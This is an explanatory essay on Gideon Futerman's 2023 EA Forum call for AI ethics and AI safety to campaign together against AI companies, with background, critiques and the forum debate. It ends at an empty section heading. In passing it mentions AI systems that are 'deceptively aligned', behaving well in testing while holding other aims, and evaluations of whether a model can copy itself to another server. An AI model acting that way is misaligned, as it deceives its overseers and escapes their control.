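# Gideon Futerman's 2023 call for an alliance between AI ethics and AI safety

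## AI ethics and AI safety when the post appeared

On 16 March 2023 Gideon Futerman published an essay titled "We are fighting a shared battle ...". He asked the AI ethics and AI safety communities, which both worry about artificial intelligence but had come to treat each other as rivals, to campaign together against the companies building it. The essay appeared on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. EA was an early backer of AI safety, so Futerman was writing largely for that community.

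AI ethics is the community of researchers and campaigners who work mainly on harms from AI systems already in use, such as biased decisions about jobs or prison sentences, surveillance, exploited labour, and the concentration of power in a few corporations. AI safety is the community that works mainly on preventing catastrophe from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. These labels are slightly misleading. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) point out that effective altruism is itself a position in moral philosophy, and that reserving the word "safety" for extinction suggests that a biased policing tool is not a safety issue for the people it affects.

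In a talk in November 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said he had learned that the AI ethics and AI safety communities "despise each other" (Häggström, 2024, *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*). Until that year, when he took leave from his university to work on safety at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, he had thought the two names were synonyms, as an outsider easily could.

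### Two communities

Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, gives the argument behind AI safety roughly as follows. Engineers can in principle build a machine far better than any human at the skills needed to gain power, and they may do so fairly soon. Unless they manage to give it goals that match human values, it may pursue other goals at humanity's expense. Safety researchers call the task of matching those goals "alignment" and the worst outcomes "existential risks", a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom brought into academic use in 2002. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) quotes his definition, under which such an outcome would either annihilate intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A permanent global dystopia could therefore count as well as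 extinction. The argument depends largely on the size of the loss. Even a small probability multiplied by the value of all future lives gives a very large expected loss, so a person can think the problem urgent without thinking the catastrophe likely.

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, traces the worry about superhuman AI to the early days of the field. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines would improve themselves and far surpass human intelligence. When early predictions of humanlike machines failed, most researchers turned to narrow, practical systems, and many came to see speculation about more ambitious ones as a threat to their respectability. The success of deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, helped bring the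 subject back in the 2010s, as did Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, whose theme several celebrities took up in public.

Bristow and colleagues trace AI ethics to a different set of fields: research on algorithmic bias and fairness, machine ethics, critical theory, and science and technology studies, the social study of how technologies come about. They describe, and go on to criticise, a stereotype in which AI ethics researchers see a biased algorithm as a symptom of unequal institutions, while safety researchers see it as a technical problem of putting human aims into code.

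The two groups also weigh people's interests differently. AI safety leans towards utilitarian reasoning, which favors the greatest number of people, including future generations, while AI ethics leans towards giving priority to the people who are already worst off. Baum finds it ironic that opposition to racial bias rests on the principle that all lives matter equally, yet extending that principle to the enormous number of people not yet born can make racial bias a much lower priority. The groups also disagree about the facts, which may matter more. Safety researchers generally expect continued progress to make uncontrollable AI agents possible, while AI ethics researchers put the chance in the foreseeable future near zero. Someone who thinks the chance is near zero will see little point in funding AI safety, whatever their moral theory.

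AI ethics and AI safety do not divide cleanly along these lines. Baum's "presentists", who want attention on existing AI, include many engineers with no particular interest in social questions, so the group is much broader than AI ethics. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also question the boundary, using the idea of a risk factor, something that may not be an existential catastrophe itself but makes one more likely or makes societies worse at responding. War between great powers is the usual example. They suggest that AI already in use can be a risk factor too, for instance by feeding an arms race between states, strengthening governments' surveillance of their citizens, or adding to the power of technology companies that states struggle to regulate. They present this as a hypothesis with plausible causal routes, but don't estimate how probable those routes are. If they are even partly right, someone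 working on surveillance today is also working on existential risk, whether or not anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do.

### What they quarrelled over

The oldest quarrel was over the distraction claim, the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention and resources away from present harms. Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, gave an early version in a 2016 opinion piece for *The New York Times*, which Baum quotes as representative. She wrote that warnings from Bostrom and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences, and she called this "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Her main concern was that developers were building discrimination into algorithms. One of her examples was software that courts used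 to assess defendants, which gave harsher results for African-Americans.

Other sceptics of those years raised similar-sounding objections on different grounds. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, arguing that nobody can work productively on a problem so remote. Oren Etzioni, another AI researcher, cited a survey in which experts did not expect superintelligence soon. Crawford's claim, unlike theirs, depends on attention being scarce, so that a conference on one subject takes attention from the other. Häggström notes that alarm about extinction could also have the opposite effect, by enlarging the audience for every question about AI and society. Researchers later tried to test which effect is larger.

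Häggström also looked for the reverse, safety researchers telling AI ethics researchers to be quiet, and found very little of it. He is hardly a neutral judge, and much of his evidence dates from after the post. Safety researchers did, however, have their own way of dismissing the other side. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) cites writers who suggested that long-term problems are far more important than present ones. To people who had spent their careers on present problems, that could easily have sounded like a dismissal of their work.

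The next dispute was over what language models are. These models are trained to predict text, and by early 2023 they powered ChatGPT and its competitors. Critics called them "stochastic parrots", implying that they recombine text without understanding it. The term comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued that such models do not understand language and succeed only at tasks that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form. On this view, readers supply the meaning themselves and so overrate the models, and talk of approaching superintelligence is hype that helps sell the product. Many in AI safety saw the same models as steps toward something dangerous. According to Bristow and colleagues, they complained that critics dismissed the models as "spicy autocorrect" without considering what autonomous agents built on them might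 do.

The safety community was also close to the AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all ran alignment research while building the systems that worried alignment researchers, and Aaronson's move to OpenAI was a common one. In a *Wired* essay that November, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, Gebru (2022) argued that effective altruism was driving AI research into "a race to proliferate harmful systems" in the name of safety. Bristow and colleagues explain how companies can profit from talk of extinction. It makes their technology sound powerful, which appeals to investors and recruits, and it steers lawmakers towards hypothetical machines and away from copyright or surveillance. Because this argument is about effects, it can hold even if the people raising the alarm are sincere, and it doesn't show that they are wrong about the risk. AI ethics had company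 ties too. Crawford worked at Microsoft, and Gebru had worked at Google until a dispute over a paper ended her job there.

### Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Gebru was co-lead of Google's ethical AI team and well known for a study showing that facial recognition made more errors on women and people of colour. In 2020 she and five co-authors, including the linguist Emily Bender, submitted the "Stochastic Parrots" paper to a conference. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), the draft covered the energy that training consumes and the difficulty of checking vast collections of internet text for racist and sexist material. Gebru and her co-authors also warned that fluent text can fool people, and argued that pursuing ever larger models had an "opportunity cost" because it took effort away from better approaches. This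 was the distraction claim applied to Big Tech's research budget.

In the published version's survey of models, the largest from 2019 had about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the largest from early 2021 had 1.6 trillion. Bender and colleagues cited an estimate that one especially energy-intensive training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. None of the main risks they discussed involved human extinction. They advised developers to consider environmental impact and financial cost first, to collect only as much data as they could document, and to explore research directions other than making models bigger.

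Both sides agree that Google's request to withdraw the paper led to Gebru's departure, which she announced on 2 December 2020, but they disagree about how she left. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication", that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that its authors had left only a day for internal review. He said Gebru had told Google she would resign unless it met certain conditions, and that the company accepted her resignation. Gebru said that Google fired her. Fortune (2020) reported that she had written to an internal mailing list accusing the company of paying lip service to diversity, and that her managers called the message "inconsistent with the duties of a manager".

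Some of Dean's reasons looked odd to colleagues. In a tweet reprinted by MIT Technology Review, Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said reviewers had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. The draft cited 128 works. More than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 others signed a letter of protest. People in both communities have since cited the case as evidence of how AI companies treat internal criticism.

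### Four proposals for reconciliation

Futerman names four earlier attempts to end the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety, all by academics and all focused more on research and policy than on campaigning.

Baum's proposal was the earliest. He had already written in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (Baum 2016) that some actions address both kinds of threat at once. In the 2018 paper, he proposed replacing the division between "presentists" and "futurists" with one between "societalists", who think AI should serve society, and "intellectualists", who pursue it for its own sake. Presentist and futurist societalists could then work together to make concern for social effects a professional norm among AI researchers, do technical work on preventing unintended harm that applies to weak and strong systems alike, and build up expertise and institutions in government. Baum advised leading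 with present issues because researchers and policymakers care about those more. He also hoped that some of the people drawn in this way would go on to care about future generations, which a suspicious reader in AI ethics could read as a plan to recruit people to the futurist side.

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh asked only that each side read the other's work. They called the perceived disconnect a mistake. They argued that people worried about the distant future should care about privacy and bias, because the policies and collaborations that form around such issues now could shape what happens later, and that people worried about the present could use the other side's forecasting and contingency planning.

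Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that the vocabulary was causing part of the trouble. "Near-term" and "long-term", they argued, run together four separate matters:

- how advanced the AI systems in question are;
- how far in the future their effects fall;
- how certain those effects are;
- how extreme they are.

Each sense of "near-term" and "long-term" is a spectrum, and a researcher can be at different points on each. Someone who studies today's algorithms because they could entrench inequality for generations is working on near-term technology but long-term effects. Confusion between the senses had led to misdirected disputes. Etzioni's survey, for example, was meant to rebut Bostrom, but Bostrom had never assumed that superintelligence was close. Prunkl and Whittlestone asked researchers to say which sense they meant, state the assumptions behind their priorities, and try to understand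 other people's. They did not expect this to end the disagreement, because someone who believes in helping the worst off first will probably still choose to work on social justice.

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas came closest to politics. Their paper *Bridging the Gap* (2021) borrowed from legal theory the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a course of action without agreeing on why it is right. For example, two legislators could both vote for compulsory outside testing of AI systems, one to catch discrimination and the other to catch dangerous capabilities, without resolving which matters more. Stix and Maas confined the idea to selected policy areas, acknowledged that such agreements have limits, and did not ask the communities to merge. Maas later advised Futerman on his essay, though he disagreed with parts of it.

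The overtures came mostly from researchers who already took catastrophic risk seriously. None of these seven authors was among the critics who had made the distraction claim. Baum worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and Prunkl worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had a reputation for focusing on long-term concerns.

### Futerman in March 2023

Futerman's did too, though AI was not his field, and he told readers at the outset that he was no expert on its governance. He worked on solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation modification (SRM), which covers proposals to cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge describes him as studying how SRM might raise or lower existential risk, during a year off from an Earth Sciences degree at Oxford. He had earlier founded a youth organisation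 campaigning for climate restoration. Futerman (2023) wrote in *RESILIENCER Workshop on SRM and Global Catastrophic Risk Report*, a message to a geoengineering mailing list, that he had convened the first workshop on that subject, in Utrecht in September 2022, with scholars from 13 institutions. He co-hosted another at Cambridge on 28 and 29 March 2023, less than two weeks after the post.

The timing mattered to Futerman, who published his post two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, on 14 March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risk, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter collected over 30,000 signatures. Bristow and colleagues recount that researchers working on AI's present harms were among its sharpest critics.

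## Futerman's argument for a political alliance

Futerman's essay is long, and he told readers which two sections to read if they wanted only the core of it. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The development of advanced AI is a political choice, so people can slow it, redirect it or stop it.
2. Present harms and existential risk both come from the unaccountable power of AI companies (the common-cause claim).
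3. Measures that curb this power would therefore reduce both kinds of harm.
4. AI ethics and AI safety have a better chance of winning those measures together than apart.
5. So they should campaign together for those measures, whatever each thinks of the other's main worry.

Futerman wanted to show that the AI ethics and AI safety communities could act together in politics without settling what language models are or whose interests count most. Someone can accept every step of his argument whether they put the chance of extinction from AI near zero or worry about little else.

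### The case against the companies

Futerman begins by arguing that AI systems get their capabilities, and their power to do harm, from developers. He writes that both kinds of harm would stop if the companies stopped developing AI now and people chose to stop deploying it. He thinks societies have accepted that technology companies may decide the future for everyone, and that societies could withdraw that acceptance. His examples of corporate power that people have curbed before are colonial-era companies, the American monopolies of the Progressive Era (around the start of the twentieth century) and the companies of postwar Germany.

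He also blamed a very small number of companies, chiefly OpenAI and DeepMind, for driving the dangerous work, rather than humanity at large. He wrote that OpenAI seemed determined to speed up the arrival of AGI, and that half its safety team had left to found another company because of its lax approach. He also wrote that Google had sacked prominent members of its ethics team (Google gives a different account of Gebru's departure) and that Microsoft had sacked an entire ethics team. These examples supported his call for an alliance because people from both communities had fallen out with their employers.

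Futerman concludes from this that AI ethics and AI safety have a common cause. He argues that AI companies can make decisions that affect much of humanity without any oversight, and that they feel free to take large risks because they meet little political opposition. Their owners keep the profits while everyone else bears the risk, and people with less power bear more of it.

His test for a cause is weak, though. If the harms would stop once the companies stopped, the companies are necessary to the harms, but that doesn't make them the root cause. Most of the harms would also stop if chip makers stopped selling chips. The test also requires that people stop *deploying* AI, and those people include employers, police forces and armies with their own reasons for using it. Futerman mentions militaries and governments, but he says they normally turn to AI because of hype from the same few companies.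 That is plausible for chatbots but much less plausible for surveillance, which governments wanted long before anyone offered them AI for it.

### The argument from two possible worlds

Futerman argues that the scientific dispute need not divide the two communities, because AGI research is dangerous in both of the worlds he considers.

Futerman first considers a world in which language models are stochastic parrots and AGI is nowhere near. Companies can still promise an AGI utopia, which brings them money and influence and draws attention away from the ordinary damage their unintelligent systems are already doing. AGI research then serves as what he calls a "fig leaf", and it makes a few companies more powerful without ever delivering what they promised.

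If superintelligence is close, the research itself risks catastrophe, and calling AGI inevitable gives an excuse to people who would rather pursue their vision of the future than avoid the danger.

Either way, the same companies gain power and expose everyone else to harm, so a campaigner doesn't need to know which case is true. Futerman makes a similar argument about putting AI systems in charge of anything important. He says unintelligent systems have already caused deaths and reinforced biases, and could even cause an existential catastrophe if a state built them into its nuclear command or someone used them to make new biochemical weapons. Superintelligent systems with that much power could do the same or worse.

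Decision theorists would call this a dominance argument. If one option is better in every possible case, nobody has to work out how likely each case is. But the argument succeeds only if restricting AGI research is better *on balance* in both worlds, and showing that the research does some harm in both doesn't establish that. For the parrot world, Futerman would have to weigh the harm against whatever good the models do, and he doesn't do so in the essay. A commenter soon challenged him on this point.

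Futerman anticipates the reply that research is harmless and governments need only regulate deployment. He rejects it in both worlds. In the parrot world he expects a slippery slope, a worry he borrows from the debate over geoengineering. Research brings a company money, expertise and influence over public debate, which make it harder to stop the company from releasing what it has built. In the superintelligence world, the danger begins before release. Rules on deployment can fail, bad actors can get hold of a finished system, and a system might be deceptively aligned, meaning that it behaves as its developers want during testing but has other aims. He compares this with guns, arguing that although people do the killing, far fewer would have died if nobody had invented guns.

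The second reason is stronger than the first, at least for readers who already believe that superintelligence is possible. The slippery slope is a prediction about politics, and regulators sometimes keep products off the market after companies have spent heavily to develop them, as with drugs that fail their trials. Futerman also opposed only the push towards ever larger and more general models under almost no regulation, which is narrower than the word "research" suggests. He said explicitly that other AI research could go on.

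### What the allies would do

Futerman thought the AI ethics and AI safety communities already shared three aims: to slow or halt research on advanced AI, cool the hype around AI, and get the public and governments to scrutinise whether and how to develop advanced AI.

He proposed to pursue them mainly by making the power of AI companies a prominent political issue. He wanted opinion pieces in major newspapers, publicity for what the companies' leaders had said about the future they were building, protests, and work through political parties. Alongside these he listed legal and regulatory measures that other people were already pursuing:

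- compute governance, meaning control over the chips and data centres that large models need;
- competition law;
- legal liability for harmful outputs of generative AI;
- copyright suits, and possibly human rights suits;
- more speculative cases modelled on climate litigation, which would use the companies' own statements about the risks they impose.

Copyright suits show how the third premise could work and where it could fail. An illustrator might sue because a company trained a model on her drawings without paying. Someone worried about extinction might support her because the suit makes training slower and more expensive. But if the company offered to pay for the drawings, the illustrator would have what she wanted, and the company could go on training larger models. A ban on training models above a certain size would raise the opposite problem, since it would leave biased systems already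 in use unchanged. The premise holds best for measures that make companies accountable in general, such as liability, and less well for those aimed at one harm.

Futerman also argued that each community had something to offer the other. He thought AI ethics had been right all along that a few powerful corporations were causing the problem, though it had underestimated how much damage they could do. He also thought it had been better at countering hype than AI safety, which had possibly sped up AI development.

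AI safety had produced techniques that made existing models behave better. Futerman named reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and Constitutional AI, in which a model revises its answers to fit a written set of principles. He doubted that either did much to reduce existential risk. AI safety could also contribute a habit of preparing for dangers that do not exist yet, a reason to intervene at the research stage before harms reach the public, and the urgency that comes with the prospect of extinction.

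The last of these fits awkwardly with the aim of cooling hype, because many in AI ethics saw talk of extinction as the hype itself. Futerman responds briefly that the prospect of catastrophe could be a useful political tool if campaigners used it to fight the companies and not to empower them. He doesn't explain how campaigners could keep control of that message once a company began repeating it.

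Futerman thought the alliance was urgent for two reasons. First, ChatGPT, the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot and then GPT-4 had brought AI more political attention than it might ever get again. Second, a new group of enthusiasts wanted to speed up AI, remove its content filters and release everything openly, and many technology boosters were treating AI ethics and AI safety as essentially the same. He feared that this group would outmanoeuvre both communities if they went on mocking each other.

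Futerman accepted that people in AI ethics and AI safety had serious personal and ethical problems with each other, and asked only that these not prevent political cooperation. He did not propose a merger, nor did he want anyone to stop technical alignment research or quiet policy work, which he thought could use much more support.

Futerman's argument for cooperation was more ambitious than any of the four earlier proposals. Stix and Maas had asked the two sides only to agree on policies. Futerman claimed that they also shared a reason to cooperate, because every major harm was an instance of power concentrating in and through AI. Baum had hoped to change professional norms among AI researchers, but Futerman wanted the two sides to oppose the AI companies by building an outside force strong enough to restrain them.

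### Precedents for stopping a technology

Futerman's main evidence that such a campaign could work came from his own field, solar geoengineering. He wrote that coalitions much smaller and poorer than the one he had in mind had "successfully halted technology development" there for at least a decade, and that similar coalitions had constrained genetically modified crops in various regions, nuclear energy, and the peaceful use of nuclear weapons. The essay gives no history of these campaigns, but in a later comment on the Forum, Futerman pointed to the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people of northern Europe and had backed a call for Harvard to shut down its geoengineering project, SCoPEx.

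That example supports his first premise, that people can contest a technology before anyone deploys it. It gives less support to the common-cause claim, because the opponent was a university rather than a company, and opponents of nuclear energy have often fought governments. His precedents for curbing companies don't show a technology being stopped. When American authorities broke up the oil monopoly, for example, they did not stop anyone drilling for oil. None of his examples clearly shows a coalition stopping a technology by attacking the power of the companies behind it.

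AI was also a harder target than geoengineering. Opponents of SCoPEx were trying to prevent an experiment. ChatGPT had already become the fastest-growing consumer software product in history, according to Kahn (2023) in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk with teaching him the importance*, so a campaign against its maker would ask many people to give up something they used. Development of geoengineering may also have halted while research continued, as Futerman's own workshops show. Scholars can study the effects of reflecting sunlight without building anything that reflects it. Research and development are harder to separate for large AI models, because a company that trains a bigger model for research then has one it could sell.

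When someone on the Forum suggested that campaigners soften their message, Futerman replied that successful campaigns against these earlier technologies had openly opposed the technologies themselves. He thought a message about injustice might work well, citing another Forum user's case study of protests against GM crops. He also still favoured the message of his 2023 essay, that both AI and letting companies build it are dangerous.

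### If the companies are only one cause among several

Futerman's argument depends most on the common-cause claim, because he derives the shared remedies from it. The claim is most plausible for large language models, where a few companies build the systems that worry both communities. It fits other cases badly. Slowing down OpenAI or DeepMind would not have helped the defendants in Crawford's example of biased court software, who needed courts to stop using the software or its makers to fix it.

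If companies are only one cause among several, the case for an alliance is narrower but still holds. The two communities could still campaign for measures that serve both, such as outside testing or legal liability, much as Stix and Maas had suggested. But they could no longer assume that a victory for one would help the other. They would have to bargain over which demands come first, and some people in each community could reasonably decide to spend their time elsewhere. Futerman's own precedents suggest that a coalition can work without a common cause, since people have opposed nuclear energy out of fear of accidents, of waste and of weapons.

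### The protests of May 2023 and his later work

Two months after the essay, Futerman made the argument in public. On 24 May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke at University College London while about half a dozen protesters stood outside. The Verge's *Sam Altman sells superintelligent sunshine as protestors call for AGI pause* quoted Futerman making almost the whole two-worlds argument. He said Altman might be "selling a grift", but in that case Altman was hyping systems with enough known harms that people should probably stop them anyway. If Altman was right about what he was building, the dangers were "far, far, far bigger". Futerman was acknowledging a difference in scale that he had played down in the essay.

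In his talk, Altman described a third scenario, in which AI becomes very powerful, stays under control and makes poor people richer. Neither half of Futerman's argument covers this scenario. He was writing for people who already thought the risks were too high, and he would have needed further arguments to persuade the admirers who, Kahn reports, mobbed Altman for selfies afterward.

The protesters gave reasons from both communities, but their demands came from AI safety. Alistair Stewart, a UCL student who helped organise the protest, told Kahn that AI was already threatening jobs and spreading bias and misinformation, and that it posed existential threats in the not very distant future. He wanted a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 until researchers had solved alignment, and the signs and leaflet that The Verge photographed were about AGI. The same article quoted Sarah Myers West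 of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, who complained that people like Altman "position accountability right out into the future". She wanted people to focus on predictive policing and facial recognition instead.

Futerman also argued with Altman in person, apparently the day before. VC Cafe's *Impressions from Sam Altman's talk in London* (2023) gives 23 May as the date of an event with an Oxford student business society at a London hotel. According to Business Insider's *Sam Altman debated the safety of AI with an Oxford University student* (2023), a protester there asked why anyone should risk building AGI if both of them thought it could be dangerous. Altman replied that a race towards AGI was bad, but that the only way to make AI safe was to build more capable systems and learn how they work. Business Insider does not name the protester. The Guardian's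 *What should the limits be?* (2023), an interview with Altman, names Futerman and says that Altman left him unconvinced.

In his later writing, Futerman turned from companies to states. In *Against Aschenbrenner*, published in July 2024, he attacked a widely read series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wanted the United States to treat superintelligence as a matter of national security and develop it first. Futerman argued that such talk of a dangerous race helps bring one about. He relied on work by Nathan Sears, who found that great powers had usually failed to deal with existential threats when they treated them as questions of national defence rather than human survival.

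That December, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race towards it raises the risk of war between great powers, losing control of the technology, and undermining liberal democracy. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it can be confident that the other will too. Inspection and verification can therefore make an agreement hold, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever its rival does. They made the case for a wider readership in AI Frontiers in April 2025.

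The 2023 essay treated governments mainly as bodies that the public could push into restraining companies. If governments are themselves racing, copyright suits and competition law are of little use against them. The later work fits well with a broader form of the common-cause claim, that the danger lies in unaccountable power, whoever holds it. In another comment, Futerman asked whether the United States would stay moderate if advanced AI allowed power to become far more concentrated than it is now. But the broader claim gives campaigners no specific opponent, and having one was much of the original claim's appeal.

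His aims also became more ambitious. Futerman wrote that he leaned increasingly towards an indefinite moratorium on AGI, and that one lasting "well beyond decades" would be very desirable if it were feasible. He distinguished this from slowing development, which ordinary safety rules, liability and rising costs could achieve, and which governments might support out of concern for fairness or cybersecurity. The alliance he proposed in 2023 suits the goal of slowing development. He thought a lasting moratorium would require states to see AGI itself as an existential threat, and campaigners who consider superintelligence a fantasy are unlikely to help persuade them.

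By December 2025 his Forum profile, under the name GideonF, listed his current work as "gradual disempowerment" at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people's labour and thinking. This can happen without anyone seizing power. An employer replaces its staff because the machines are cheaper, its competitors follow, and governments come to depend less on their citizens' work. Restraining OpenAI and DeepMind might slow that process, but the pressure to replace people would remain.

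## The debate on the EA Forum

Futerman posted *We are fighting a shared battle* (2023) under the username Deogin, an anagram of Gideon. The post drew eleven comments, five of them his own. The exchange was quick and mostly polite. A copy of the thread shows David Mathers objecting 24 minutes after the essay went up and Futerman answering him four minutes later.

No commenter wanted the AI ethics and AI safety communities to stay entirely separate. The most detailed critic began with four points of agreement, including that many people on both sides would support rules for responsible development. Critics argued that the differences between the communities matter more than Futerman allowed, or that his plan would fail. None of the commenters identified themselves as part of AI ethics, so the thread is not evidence of how people in that field viewed the proposed alliance.

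### The price of having allies

The anonymous commenter who gave the detailed criticism doubted that the two sides would still agree on a general measure once they discussed its contents. Evaluations, or "evals", test what an AI model can do or tends to do. If ARC Evals, a group (now called METR) that tested models for dangerous capabilities, met a hypothetical "AI Ethics Evals", the commenter wrote, both would call evaluations important but disagree strongly about which ones to run. ARC Evals might want to test whether a model can copy itself to another server, while the ethics group might want to test whether it marks down job applicants with foreign names.

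The commenter also warned that coalitions dilute their members' goals and make frank reasoning harder. Someone in AI safety might keep a thought to themselves because "our allies in AI ethics will think it's weird". The commenter did not rule out alliances but thought people tend to underrate these drawbacks.

One commenter pointed out that Futerman had not proposed a merger. The commenter said each community could run the evaluations it cared about, and that more demand, money and infrastructure for testing would probably help both. Futerman agreed. He summed up the cooperation he had in mind as "Not everyone, not all the time, not on everything." He wanted as many evaluations of both kinds as possible, partly because every hurdle slows the companies down, even one they set for themselves.

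This answer stops working when somebody has to choose between tests. A law that requires companies to pass tests before releasing a model has to specify the tests, and a regulator with a small staff has to decide which to check first. Futerman's own reason for liking evaluations, that they delay companies, would also worry both sets of testers. If a test is valuable because of the delay, it hardly matters what the test measures, and a company could satisfy the law with a slow, useless one.

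In another reply, on frank reasoning, a commenter argued that allies also bring knowledge, since no group knows everything, so a critic has to weigh what an alliance adds against what it suppresses. That is fair, though nobody in the thread tried to weigh them. A safety researcher can also learn a good deal from AI ethics without an alliance, just by reading it, which is roughly what Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh had asked for in 2019. The pressure to keep quiet comes from signing statements and sharing platforms, which is what Futerman was proposing.

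The anonymous commenter also wanted the essay to include more uncertainty and more counterarguments. Futerman said he had left counterarguments out because the essay was already very long and he probably couldn't give the strongest ones against his own beliefs. He added that critics would probably have to show that *some* more coalition building would be bad, not just that a lot more would be.

The anonymous commenter had not shown that, or tried to. But the standard depends on a little cooperation doing at least a little good. An alliance might be too small to win anything and still large enough to make its members careful about what they say, in which case the first steps would be the harmful ones. The objection doesn't defeat the proposal, but it means the allies need to agree on what a measure contains before they campaign for it.

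### Whether the size of the risk matters

Mathers criticized Futerman's argument about two possible worlds, the parrot world and the superintelligence world. Mathers wrote that if superintelligence is no threat, AI's expected harms are much smaller and its benefits are much more likely to outweigh them. Anyone proposing to block AI progress in general therefore needs to know which world they are in.

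In an example with invented numbers, AI's benefits are valued at 100 and its ordinary harms at −40, for a total of +60. A 2% chance of a catastrophe valued at −10,000 adds an expected loss of 200, which lowers the total to −140. The total becomes negative once the chance of catastrophe passes 0.6%, so two people who agree about everything else can disagree about whether AI is good on balance because one puts that chance at 0.1% and the other at 2%.

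Futerman replied with his example of unintelligent AI in nuclear command. Mathers answered that the expected harm could still be much lower, and that this danger called for much more targeted action. In the invented numbers, a 0.1% chance of the same catastrophe subtracts 10 and leaves AI's total at +50. A rule keeping AI out of nuclear command could remove that risk with little loss of AI's benefits. Mathers added that wind farms also harm wildlife but are not bad overall.

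Futerman also pointed out that Mathers's position implied that people in AI ethics, who mostly dismiss the risk of extinction, should be keener on AI than people in AI safety, yet in practice they were more hostile. Mathers attributed this to people not always being rational. He suspected, without much confidence, that many in AI ethics saw the technology as a symbol of a kind of masculinity they disliked, while many in AI safety thought AI was cool and hoped it would bring something like paradise. He also thought people are often insensitive to scale, so someone who considers a thing fairly harmful may denounce it as fiercely as someone who considers it deadly.

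Futerman touched on a less cynical explanation when he said that the comparison depends heavily on one's ethical viewpoint. Someone who prioritizes the people who are worst off might count the same ordinary harms as 120 instead of 40, and so reach −20 without believing in any risk of extinction.

In his last reply to Mathers, Futerman narrowed his claim to people who already thought the risks of the current path were too high. Whatever their reasons, he argued, the question of whether AI systems were stochastic parrots or a step towards superintelligence "stops mattering very much" for them. He was not addressing people who thought AGI was far off and present harms unimportant.

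This preserves the alliance, because people at −20 and −140 both have reason to oppose the companies. But it leaves no hope of persuading the undecided, who now have to estimate the risk before they can join.

The size of the risk also matters after they have joined. Suppose regulation could cut the ordinary harms from 120 to 50 without reducing the benefits. The person at −20 would move to +50, which is better than the zero from a complete halt, and so would want the companies regulated and kept running. For the person at −140, removing every ordinary harm would still leave −100, so a halt would look far better. The two could campaign together for the regulation, but they would disagree about a halt, and "slow or halt" was the first of the aims Futerman thought they shared.

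### States that want the technology

A day later keller_scholl, who began by saying the comment had no connection to the US government, questioned Futerman's precedents, such as nuclear energy. keller_scholl argued that regulation, sometimes helped by public fear, had held those technologies back for decades, but that this works as long as governments don't see the technology as a core national interest, and the United States and China both saw AI that way. keller_scholl quoted the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, as saying that Xi Jinping believed leadership in AI would be critical to military and economic power, and added that Trump and Biden had both treated AI as an area where America should stay ahead. No one, keller_scholl wrote, had ever persuaded two superpowers to give up a militarily useful technology while tensions between them were rising. In keller_scholl's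 view, campaigners might slow AI down, but it "very much is inevitable if it is useful".

Futerman conceded that the criticism "may be straightforwardly correct". He then gave several reasons why it might not be:

- States had already agreed to restrict biological weapons, so the case might not be unprecedented.
- Other plans for governing AI ask for something just as unlikely, such as trusting one developer to build a transformative technology and never misuse it.
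- Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that worried him, might be no more useful to armies than narrow systems, so military AI could continue without them.
- Private companies were building nearly all of these models, and neither the American military nor the Chinese government was likely to accept such a challenge to its power.

Biological weapons are a mixed precedent. The 1972 convention banned them during the Cold War, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme. His last point could also weaken his case, because a government that feels threatened by a company can take control of its models and keep building them. His reply depends most on the claim about military usefulness, which was a guess about how the technology would develop. If armies come to rely on large general models, governments will have a reason to protect the developers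 from the coalition.

The objection applies more strongly to the demands of AI safety than to those of AI ethics. A government that wants the most powerful models can still let courts throw out biased sentencing software, since it loses no strategic advantage by doing so, but it will resist a limit on the size of models. The demands that states are most willing to grant are therefore likely to matter least to people worried about extinction, and a joint campaign could succeed for AI ethics while achieving little for AI safety.

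### Barnett and the wrong restrictions

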